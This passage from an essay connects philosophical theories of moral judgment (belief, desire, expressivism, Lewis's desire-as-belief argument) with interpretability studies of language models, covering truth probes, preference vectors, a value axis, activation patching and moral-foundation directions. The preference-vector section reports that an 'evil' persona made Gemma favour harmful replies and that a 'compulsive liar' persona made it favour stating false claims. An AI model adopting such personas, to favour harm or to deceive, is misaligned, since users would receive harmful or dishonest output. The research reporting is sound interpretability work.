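Cognitivists and quasi-realists would both expect moral and factual claims to share an axis for assent, so finding one would not favour either side of the main debate about moral judgment. Cognitivists think that accepting either kind of claim is believing it. Quasi-realists such as Blackburn want to explain how people can accept, reject and argue about moral claims as they do factual ones. Incurvati and Schlöder's theory goes further and treats assent and disapproval as separate attitudes. A shared axis for valence would be more surprising, because Ayer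 could explain why moral verdicts lay along it but not why claims about the alphabet did.

### Pushing on a condemnation

Steering a model along the axis while it judges condemnations such as "Torture is wrong" would show whether the axis represents assent or valence. If it represents assent, steering towards "support" should make the model more likely to accept the statement. If it represents valence, the same steering should make torture seem less bad, and the model should become less likely to accept it.

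| Statement | Push along an assent direction | Push along a valence direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness is good. | More acceptance | More acceptance |
| Kindness is wrong. | More acceptance | Less acceptance |
| Torture is good. | More acceptance | More acceptance |
| Torture is wrong. | More acceptance | Less acceptance |

Researchers should also swap the meanings of the answer letters A and B. If a push along the direction raises the probability of whichever letter means "support", the direction represents the model's stance rather than a preference for a letter.

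Lu and colleagues' open-ended task may already provide some of the data for a first check, because it included calls to ban unpaid internships, abolish tipping in restaurants and tax "fast fashion" heavily. Pushing the model towards support moved its conclusions towards support on average across the 30 statements. If its conclusions on these negative proposals moved the same way as on the others, the axis would look more like assent than valence. The test would be imperfect, because a model pushed along a valence direction might come to see a ban itself as good. "Torture is wrong" would be a clearer test because it doesn't propose an action that the model could come to see as good.

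Researchers also need to compare truth and sentiment when the model isn't asked for a verdict. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted directions for both in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions for truth, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They read the hidden state at the end of each answer or review, without asking the model to judge it. The best probes for both properties had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, so both can be read without a verdict. Scoring the reviews along the truth direction, and the answers along the sentiment direction, would show how much the two overlap in this setting.

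The overlap between truth and sentiment could be different for reading than for steering. At the same level of side effects on unrelated text, the best probe for truth changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, though the difference of means was a worse probe. Researchers would therefore have to compare truth and sentiment twice, once with the directions that read them best and once with the directions that steer best.

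The same method could then score bare moral sentences along both directions. "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is fine" would be a useful pair because the sentence most people accept is the more negative one. A sentiment direction should rank "Stealing is fine" higher, while a direction for truth or assent should rank it lower.

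## Belief, desire and the preference vector

A model might accept "Stealing is wrong" the way it accepts "Paris is in France", or its acceptance might be more like wanting people not to steal. Philosophers usually separate belief from desire by direction of fit, and Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up the same. But if the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A desire is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's.

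Belief and desire also play different roles in action. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, but leave it at home if they enjoy getting wet. Neither the belief nor the desire is enough to settle what they do, since a person who wants to stay dry still needs a view about the weather. In 1987, the philosopher Michael Smith used such differences to make direction of fit more precise. The belief that a cup is full tends to disappear when we see that the cup is empty, whereas the desire that it be full tends to persist and prompt us to fill it.

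Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. Researchers can find a representation with a probe, but to learn what that representation disposes a model to do, they need to steer the model or examine a record of its choices.

Moral judgments seem to have features of both belief and desire. Beddor (2022), in *Noncognitivism Without Expressivism*, imagines Ana, who says she is firmly convinced that everyone ought to give to charity but feels no inclination to give. Most of us would wonder whether she really thinks so, which suggests that the judgment involves a desire. But Ana can also be fairly sure or very sure that people ought to give, as she can with a belief about the weather. We could explain this mixture by saying that the judgment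 is a desire, or that the desire is a belief that giving is good, but each explanation faces a formal objection.

### How sure and how bad

The objection to treating the judgment as a desire comes from Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, first published in 2002. Moral judgments vary in how confident the person is and in how important they take the matter to be. *Metaethical Implications* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows that a judgment can be high in one and low in the other. For example, someone might have little confidence that they have a strong reason to save a stranger's two children at the cost of their own child's life, and great confidence that they have a weak reason to satisfy their whims.

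Desires vary in strength, which can represent either importance or confidence, but not both. They also vary in stability, but stability isn't confidence. A person whose strong moral opinions change with every newspaper she reads may be confident each time.

Noncognitivists could try to distinguish importance from confidence by adding a desire about desires. The strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises would represent importance, and the strength of her desire to have that desire would represent confidence. MacAskill and colleagues object that the two roles could just as well be swapped. They also imagine a demon who will harm Mary's family unless she wants to keep all her promises. Mary would then strongly desire to want to keep them, but she would be no more confident that she has a reason to do so.

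Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, looks for the missing structure in the desires of an imagined person, a cleverer and fully informed version of oneself. My confidence that I ought to give up smoking is my confidence that this improved self would want me to, and the importance of giving up is how strongly it would want that. The account remains noncognitivist because I must also want to act as my improved self would wish. But I could be certain what my improved self would want and still doubt that what it wants is right. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the theory accounts for uncertainty about a matter of fact but not about morality itself.

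*Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli, 2012) instead uses Schroeder's analysis, on which thinking an act wrong is being for blaming people for it. How strongly someone is for blaming represents their confidence that the act is wrong, and how much blame they are for represents the wrong's importance. *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (Bykvist and Olson, 2012) gives the example of a person who is sure that not paying taxes is a minor wrong, and so is strongly for blaming people mildly for it. Someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming people severely for it.

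Bykvist and Olson accept that the two amounts can vary independently, but argue that being for behaves too differently from confidence. Confidence has a maximum, which is certainty, but we could always want something more than we do. Depression also tends to weaken people's motives. A depressed person who becomes less for praising charity work would count as less certain that charity work is right, although depression doesn't make anyone less certain that 2 + 2 = 4. We can also be more certain of a sum than of a moral theory, which is hard to explain if one certainty is a degree of belief and the other a degree of something else.

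Sepielli tries to define a maximum degree of being for something by borrowing from probability theory, which assigns a probability of 1 to the claim that something or other will happen. In the same way, a person would be fully for "blaming or not blaming". Bykvist and Olson reply that anyone slightly unsure whether an act is wrong would then favour "blaming or not blaming" over blaming, which is like wanting to be happy but wanting even more to be either happy or not happy.

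On a common view, someone's confidence that it will rain consists roughly in the bets they would make on rain, where a bet can be any case of risking something they care about. In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) argues that expressivists can say the same about confidence that an act is wrong, rather than looking for extra structure inside the desire. This is the most promising of the replies, because it puts moral and factual certainty on one scale. It faces the problem of deciding who wins a bet on a moral claim, but Ridge mentions Dreier's view that realists face it too.

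Smith's argument also applies to a score along one direction in a model's hidden states. In the invented example below, badness runs from 0 to 10, and the score is certainty multiplied by badness. Such a score would be a sensible guide to what to avoid.

| Claim | Certainty that it is wrong | How bad, if wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a pen home from the office is wrong. | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
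| Eating fish is wrong. | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The score alone doesn't show whether the model assigns a high probability to a trivial wrong or a low probability to a grave one. A score for certainty would distinguish the two claims but would not measure how bad the acts are. A model needs at least two directions to represent both certainty and severity.

Researchers could test whether a factual truth direction tracks certainty or badness by comparing verdicts that a model gives with equal confidence, such as "Torture is wrong" and "Pushing into a queue is wrong". If the direction tracks certainty, the two sentences should score about the same. A large difference would suggest that it also tracks badness. But finding separate directions for certainty and badness would not refute expressivism, because the expressivists Lenman and Sepielli also represent the two separately.

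### Can a desire be a belief about what is good?

The other explanation of why moral judgments motivate is that wanting something just is believing it to be good. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988), and again in a 1996 sequel, that this view conflicts with the standard mathematics of rational belief and choice.

Let A be "Mia keeps her promise" and G be "It is good for Mia to keep her promise". Tom's belief in G is C(G), a probability between 0 and 1, and his desire for A is V(A), on the same scale. The proposal is that V(A) = C(G) in every rational state of belief. Decision theory, in the version Lewis used, defines the desirability of A as an average:

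V(A) = Σ C(w | A) · v(w)

Here w is a way things could turn out, v(w) is its value to Tom, and C(w | A) is its probability given that A is true. The argument has four steps.

1. The average covers only outcomes in which A is true, so learning that A is true leaves V(A) unchanged.
2. Learning that A is true changes Tom's belief in G from C(G) to C(G | A).
3. The proposal must hold both before and after Tom learns this. V(A) therefore equals both C(G) and C(G | A), so these two are equal. Whether Mia keeps her promise can have no bearing on how likely it is that keeping it is good.
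4. C(G) and C(G | A) must stay equal whatever else Tom learns. But some evidence raises C(G) and leaves C(G | A) where it was.

For example, suppose Tom values outcomes in which Mia keeps her promise at 1 if keeping it is good and 0 if it is not. A reliable friend then tells him, "If Mia breaks her promise, then keeping it would have been good." This rules out one of the four possibilities, that Mia breaks her promise and keeping it would not have been good. The probabilities of the other three add up to 0.8, so Tom divides each by 0.8 to make them add up to 1 again.

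| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mia keeps it, and keeping it is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Mia keeps it, and keeping it is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Mia breaks it, and keeping it is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Mia breaks it, and keeping it is not good | 0.2 | 0 |
| Belief that keeping it is good, C(G) | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Desire that Mia keep it, V(A) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Tom's desire is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 before the news and 0.375 ÷ 0.625 after it, which is 0.6 both times. He has become more confident that keeping the promise is good without wanting Mia to keep it any more than he did. This isn't irrational, so his desire can't be the same thing as his belief.

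The Australian philosopher Huw Price replied in 1989 that a desire for A should match the belief that A is good on the assumption that A is true:

V(A) = C(G | A)

In Tom's case both sides are 0.6 before and after the news. The amendment is natural, since how much Tom wants Mia to keep her promise should depend on what he thinks things would be like if she did. But it gives less support to the idea that beliefs motivate than it seems to. With the values in the example, Price's equation follows from the definition of V(A), so someone who thinks Tom's desires determine those values, and that beliefs alone motivate nobody, can accept it too.

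Lewis's result is compatible with people usually wanting what they believe to be good. But it implies that if a language model reasoned as decision theory requires, one score could not represent both its belief that an outcome is good and its desire for that outcome, even if the two agreed on most prompts. Real models may not reason this way, and a model that used a single score for both would violate decision theory in cases like Tom's.

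### A moral description and a desire-like belief

Most noncognitivists are also expressivists about moral language, but Beddor argues that the two views can be separated. Beddor treats "People ought to give to charity" as an ordinary description and adopts the standard theory of "ought", on which the sentence is true if people give to charity in the worlds that rank highest in the context. The Frege–Geach problem therefore does not arise.

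Beddor's theory is noncognitivist in its account of what it takes to believe such a sentence. Ana believes that people ought to give if, in every situation she thinks she might be in, the outcomes that best satisfy her own desires are ones in which people give. This is different from believing something about her desires. Suppose that Ana cares only about people's wellbeing, but her psychoanalyst has convinced her that she cares only about possessions. She sees a drowning child whom she could easily save, though doing so would ruin her clothes. On Beddor's theory, she believes that she ought to save the child, because her moral beliefs depend on the desires she actually has. If moral beliefs were beliefs about one's own desires, she would think that she ought to let the child drown.

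The theory also distinguishes thinking that something is optional from having no view, which an account based on simple disapproval could not do. Cara is indifferent to whether people give, whatever the facts about charity are. Dev thinks giving is required if it relieves suffering and optional if it doesn't, but he doesn't know whether it does. The theory implies that Cara believes giving is not required, while Dev has no belief either way.

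*Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty* objects that people who know their own beliefs and desires could never be morally uncertain on this theory. The theory can allow for Dev's uncertainty, an apparent counterexample, only because he doesn't know whether charity works. If he found out, his desires would settle the question, and on this theory he could no longer wonder whether giving is required. So the objection succeeds for the kind of uncertainty that matters most to Smith's argument, in which someone knows the relevant facts and is still unsure of the verdict.

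Beddor acknowledges a further difficulty about conversation. If Ana's sentence described her own desires, for instance, a listener could accept it as true without coming to want people to give. The listener would learn something about Ana without acquiring her moral belief. Beddor sketches two replies, but this gap between the sentence and the belief is a real weakness of the theory.

If Beddor is right, a truth direction could classify "Stealing is wrong" correctly without showing whether the model believes that stealing is wrong. Researchers would also need to know what the model prefers.

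### Fitting a preference vector

A preference vector is a direction that predicts which of two options a model will choose. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for one in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed each model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, everyday user requests and requests for harmful material.

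From these choices the researchers calculated a utility for each task, a number for how strongly the model favours it. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where μ_A and μ_B are the utilities of the two tasks and Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If one task's utility is a point higher than another's, the model should choose it about 84% of the time.

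Gilg and colleagues then fitted a probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the end of a prompt containing only that task. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When they left one topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

A probe could predict choices well without finding anything like a preference. Gemma often chooses mathematics, so a probe that only detected mathematics would predict many of its choices. As a baseline, the researchers fitted another probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. This probe was less accurate than the ones fitted on hidden states, and the gap was wider on topics absent from the probes' training data.

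Changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same gives stronger evidence. When researchers told the model "you adore cheese" or the opposite, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese and similar subjects moved with the model's choices (correlation of about 0.95). In a finer test, they compared pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether one sentence expressed a liking or dislike for a topic. In Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

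The researchers also gave Gemma an "evil" persona. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and filled in a reply that complied with each request. Without a persona, the harmful replies scored an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. On the encoder's probe, the harmful replies scored 3.23 points lower without a persona and still scored 1.01 points lower under the evil persona, so the content of the text doesn't seem to explain the reversal. However, the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, or at the end of the user's request, the gap only shrank.

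To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the hidden states over one task in the prompt and subtracted it over the other. At layer 23 of Gemma, this could move the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17%, even though it used tasks Gemma was already undecided between. It used a probe fitted at layer 31, whereas the later experiments found that steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, which may explain much of the difference.

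In Gemma, the preference vector plays much of the role philosophers assign to desire, because it changes with what the model favours and steering with it changes what the model does. The evidence for Qwen is weaker, since steering had no comparable effect there.

### Why the vector separates true from false

Gilg and colleagues also scored 500 true and 500 false claims of common knowledge along the vector, using only claims that both models reliably judged correctly. In one version of the test, which asked the model to say the claim, the true claims scored higher, with a Cohen's d of about 1.9 in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread within each group. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. A direction fitted only on choices between tasks can thus separate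 true claims from false ones fairly well.

A preference for saying true things would explain this result more simply than a direction shared by belief and desire. A helpful assistant may prefer the task of stating a true claim to that of stating a false one. The model could represent truth along some other direction and use it to compute its preference for the task, much as a person who hates lying uses their beliefs to avoid it.

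The results under a lying persona support this explanation. With a prompt describing Gemma as a compulsive liar, d went from 1.9 to −1.84, so false claims scored higher than true ones by almost the same margin as true claims had led before. Gemma probably still represented which claims were true, since it seems to have needed that information to reverse the order. A liar prefers to say false things, so a preference should reverse with the role, but a belief about where Paris is should not change. When Ying and colleagues ran a comparable test with a prompt for Llama to pretend to be dishonest, ordinary truth probes fell to near chance but did not reverse.

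Even a preference for saying true things may not be needed to explain these results. The text encoder's probe separated true claims from false ones about as well as Gemma's, and it too reversed when the prompt demanded lies. The encoder never chose between tasks, although the researchers fit its probe to Gemma's choices. Features of the text, such as how plausible a claim sounds and whether the prompt asks for lies, could therefore account for much of the result. The case for a preference is stronger for harmful tasks, where the encoder's probe did not reverse under the evil persona.

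The vector might also track obedience to the role the prompt assigns. Gilg and colleagues point out that they fitted it without giving the model any role, and that steering could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks. If steering increased obedience, that persona should have chosen the harmful task regardless of which task they applied it to. An overlap with the Valence-Assent Axis is harder to exclude, because a true claim also calls for a favourable answer.

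Asking a model for a useful falsehood would help to separate truth from preference without giving the model a persona. If a teacher asks for a wrong answer to include in a multiple-choice quiz, a helpful model should prefer to supply a false one. That answer should then score high on a preference vector but still low on a truth direction.

For moral claims, researchers must also separate a preference for saying a sentence from a preference about an act. A model may favour saying "Stealing is wrong" and also favour refusing to help someone steal. A high score for the sentence would show only that the model favours saying it, which a cognitivist, an expressivist and an error theorist could all accept. Expressivists need evidence that the model's verdict depends on its attitude to stealing itself.

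Steering could provide some evidence. Researchers could push the hidden states over the word "stealing" up or down along the preference vector, then ask whether stealing is wrong and, as a control, whether it is common. If the push changed the moral verdict much more than the factual answer, the verdict would seem to depend on a desire-like state. Lowering the preference scores of everything in a prompt would be a rough version of Bykvist and Olson's case of depression. On Sepielli's theory, the model should then become less certain of its moral verdicts but stay as certain of its arithmetic.

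### Expecting to succeed

A direction that looks like a preference may track something closer to a belief. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the model is to succeed at its current task. They took the word "value" from reinforcement learning, where it means the expected reward from a system's current position.

The researchers started with 300 invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph the assistant wrote after working out the rule, they averaged the hidden states before the words that satisfied the rule and those after, then subtracted the first average from the second. The value axis is the mean of these differences across conversations.

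The axis also works on tasks unlike the game. After Qwen had answered problems from an American mathematics competition, the researchers asked whether its answer was correct and filled in "yes" or "no". "Yes" scored higher on the axis, but "no" scored higher when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't simply represent a favourable word. Steering towards high value made the model less likely to go back and correct itself, and steering towards low value made it more likely.

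Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over others in a list. When the words appeared in the model's own reply, the share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest rose from 21% to 36.2%. The researchers found no such increase when the words appeared in the user's message. Raising a word's value there also didn't make the model choose it more often. This is the clearest contrast with Gilg and colleagues' vector, which controlled Gemma's choices when they applied it to the options in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues infer that the value axis reflects the model's confidence in how it is doing, not how desirable the word is.

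An estimate of success is mistaken if the model goes on to fail, so it has the direction of fit of a belief, even though it affects what the model does next. But the belief is about the model's own performance, so it needn't match the truth of what the model writes. For example, a model writing a false quiz answer that a teacher asked for might score high on the value axis and low on a truth direction.

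The axis could also mislead researchers who apply it to moral questions. Among 55,000 real prompts, politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?" had some of the lowest scores, while requests to extract specific information from a text had some of the highest. This pattern was absent before post-training. A question about whether euthanasia is wrong might likewise score low because the model predicts that any answer would be poorly received, even if it represents a settled verdict.

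## Moral judgment and other kinds of evaluation

A model that classifies theft as wrong may also classify interrupting people as rude, skipping a safety check as unwise and a botched mural as ugly. It might have a separate mechanism for moral claims, or it might make all these judgments with one general mechanism for evaluation. The difference matters for truth directions because a direction that moral claims share with claims about manners and taste may have nothing to do with facts.

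Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment in people is distinct from other kinds of evaluation. In 1983 Elliot Turiel distinguished moral violations from breaches of convention because people see moral violations as more serious, and as wrong everywhere, even when an authority permits them. Others, including Jonathan Haidt, treat moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity.

### A moral direction in BERT

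An early search for a moral direction could not tell these possibilities apart. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They put verbs such as "lie", "steal" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and applied principal component analysis to the model's representations of them. The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variation. Scores along it correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. Random sets of verbs gave a moderate correlation at best.

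The scores depended on more than single words, since "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4. But "greeting", which is mostly a matter of manners, scored 0.8, above "helping" at 0.5, and "eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as "stealing". The human ratings don't isolate morality either, because someone can answer yes to "Should I greet my guests?" out of politeness or self-interest. The high correlation with these ratings shows that the direction roughly matched what people think one should do, whether or not their reasons are moral.

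### Separating morality from other norms

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) presents a test for this problem. It points out that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A part of the model that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three.

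They therefore wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by a particular standard. Five annotators, who didn't know which standard each pair was meant to test, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with them about which version was better and which type of standard applied.

| Standard | Example | Pairs kept |
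|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting or mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| None, but one thing is better | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 40 |

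The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3. The pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence averaged 0.2.

Liga and colleagues call the harvest pairs descriptive, but the model still has to classify the harvest as good or bad. The study therefore compares moral evaluation with other kinds of evaluation, and includes no plain statements of fact such as "Paris is in France".

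The researchers tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase came after two example sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, and ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The model's preference within a pair is

gap = S(better version) − S(worse version)

where S is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad".

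### Activation patching and shares

Liga and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of a model that produce this gap. This method copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark copied hidden states this way, from the prompt about Toronto into the one about Chicago. Liga and colleagues instead copied the output of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ran the model on "Mocking a crying child", replaced one head's output with its output for "Comforting a crying child", and recorded the change in S. They repeated this for every head and every pair.

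The obvious next step is to look for heads with larger effects on moral pairs than on control pairs. In a first experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, the controls included pairs about the weather in Paris, and 442 of the 512 heads passed this test. It would be strange if so many heads specialised in morality. An invented example with three heads shows how the test can go wrong.

| Head | Effect on moral pair | Effect on control pair | Share on moral pair | Share on control pair |
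|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.06 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10% | 10% |

Every head has twice as much effect on the moral pair, so all three look moral. But the model divides the work among them in the same way each time. To remove the overall difference, Liga and colleagues divided each head's effect by the sum for all heads:

share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effect of each head|

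Better controls reduce the problem too. The weather pairs used as controls had different answer words from the moral pairs, such as "warm" and "cold", and didn't end in "is morally". On average, heads in Llama-3.2-1B had 2.25 times as much effect on the moral pairs as on the weather pairs. When the researchers instead used pairs about other norms, with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs, the ratio fell to 1.03.

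Testing heads on the same pairs used to choose them would also distort the results, because some heads will have done well on those pairs by luck. The researchers therefore chose ten heads per model using 73 older moral pairs and tested those heads on the new pairs.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

When the prompt included "morally", the ten heads' share of the effect was, on average across the models, the same for moral pairs as for pairs about the other four norms (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would be too small a difference to call the heads specifically moral.

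Removing the two example sentences raised the ratio slightly, to 1.12 with "morally". The ratio was still 1.08 when "socially" replaced "morally", so most of this small preference probably isn't due to the word "morally".

To check whether they had chosen the wrong heads, the researchers selected ten new ones using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of only 1.04, and heads selected in the same way on pairs about other norms favoured those pairs by 1.01.

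The ten original heads weren't specific to norms either. Their share was about a fifth larger for pairs about the four non-moral norms than for pairs about things, such as the harvest, but only the norm pairs describe people. The researchers therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person whom nobody is judging, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share for these new pairs as for the norm pairs. With it, their share for the new pairs was about halfway between their shares for the norm pairs and the pairs about things.

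To check whether the models rely on the heads, Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average. When the prompt included "morally", this removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. They also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half unacceptable and half acceptable, such as training a large dog to shake hands. On these scenarios, the same intervention removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the two classes, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

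The ETHICS result shows that the heads matter for text the researchers didn't write. Because all the scenarios test moral judgment, this result alone can't show whether the heads are specific to morality. The heads also leave most of each preference unexplained, and some of the remaining components could be more specialised.

The role of these heads may depend partly on the form of the answer. When the researchers showed both versions of a pair and asked the model to choose option A or B, removing the heads still reduced the gap on moral pairs by 24%. But the effect was larger than that of removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore strongest when a model answers in words such as "good" and "wrong".

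### Features that follow the word "morally"

Researchers also look for moral concepts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. A feature active on moral prompts and inactive on neutral ones seems to represent morality. Liga and colleagues found between 37 and 222 such features in each of 14 sets, which covered seven of their models.

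Most of these features responded to the word at the end of the prompt. In one set from Llama-3.2-1B, their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.001 on neutral prompts with neutral endings. When the researchers swapped the endings, average activation rose to 0.096 on the neutral prompts and fell to 0.007 on the moral ones. On the new pairs, phrases such as the one about the harvest, when followed by "is morally", produced 70% to 99% as much activation as moral phrases. The features also responded to "ethically" at about four fifths of their usual level and to "socially" at about half.

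A probe fitted to separate moral sentences from neutral ones could make the same mistake if only the moral sentences contain words such as "morally" or "wrong". However, these feature sets captured little of what changed between the better and worse versions of a pair, so the hidden states could represent moral content that none of the features capture.

### What seems to be specific to morality

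The models do distinguish moral matters from others. When Liga and colleagues followed a phrase with "is a matter of", the models gave the annotators' standard the highest probability of the five in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier could identify the standard even from the output of the ten heads, with 83% accuracy, although it did just as well with ten random heads.

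The information has only a small effect on the verdict. For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found a direction for words such as "morality" and "ethics", using a method that estimates from a hidden state which words the model is disposed to output. Removing that direction, or swapping it for the direction of another standard, reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. The gaps on other pairs fell less or not at all.

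The result for neurons was similar. In four Llama models, removing the neurons that best distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms reduced the moral gap by 5% to 9%, but only when the prompt didn't include "morally". The researchers also compared situations that differ in who bears the harm, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own. Removing the neurons weakened both verdicts about equally, so the neurons seem to respond to the kind of danger more than to whether the matter is moral.

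The models' answers did depend somewhat on who was harmed. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference was stronger when the harm fell on someone else, and it was weaker in none. So the lack of specialised heads doesn't mean models treat moral and prudential matters identically.

### Directions for six moral foundations

Other researchers have found directions that look specific to morality. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) started from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. The version used in the paper has six: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson fitted a probe on 32 pairs of sentences, each pairing a moral sentence with a similar neutral one. The study used three OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion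 parameters.

In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six directions was about 0.26, so the concerns are distinct but have something in common. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson fitted six more probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between their directions was only 0.013.

The choice of neutral sentences has a large effect on such numbers. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that two concepts, c₁ and c₂, and the neutral sentences, n, point in three directions at right angles to one another and have equal lengths. The two fitted directions are c₁ − n and c₂ − n, and their cosine is

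(c₁ − n)·(c₂ − n) / (|c₁ − n| |c₂ − n|) = |n|² / 2|n|² = 0.5

The concepts have nothing in common, but we subtracted the same thing from both. Giving each concept its own neutral sentences avoids this, so the moral figure of 0.26 is not an artefact of a shared subtraction.

The control leaves a larger gap. Tense, number and formality have little to do with one another, so we would not expect their directions to be similar. People have strong feelings about care, fairness and loyalty, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common component could be emotional charge rather than morality. Probes for rudeness, imprudence, ugliness and bad reasoning, each with its own neutral sentences, would make a better comparison. If their directions were as close to the moral ones as the moral ones are to each other, the common component would be evaluation in general.

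*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does include a control for norms. Yu, Yi and colleagues built directions for five foundations in 14 models and compared moral violations with breaches of social convention. They also scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the models without post-training, the moral posts and the social-norm baseline differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.69, so the two groups' scores overlap a great deal.

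Yu and colleagues take the five directions as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several irreducible parts, over the view that it all comes down to harm. But the directions could differ because disobeying a boss and betraying a friend are different topics, in which case five kinds of bad manners might separate just as well. Steering along the directions systematically changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about the foundations in 68 of 70 cases. It also shifted their answers about political ideology and personal values, which suggests that the effects extend beyond morality.

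### Directions for ethical theories

Other experiments compare ethical theories. Deontologists judge acts by rules and duties, utilitarians by consequences for wellbeing, and virtue ethicists by the character the acts express. A model could represent these theories separately or reduce them all to one scale of acceptability.

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) fitted probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used the five parts of ETHICS, which cover these three theories as well as justice and commonsense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on deontology had an accuracy of 0.67 on virtue, while one fitted on commonsense morality had an accuracy of 0.51 on justice, about the same as guessing. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models don't use a single scale from good to bad.

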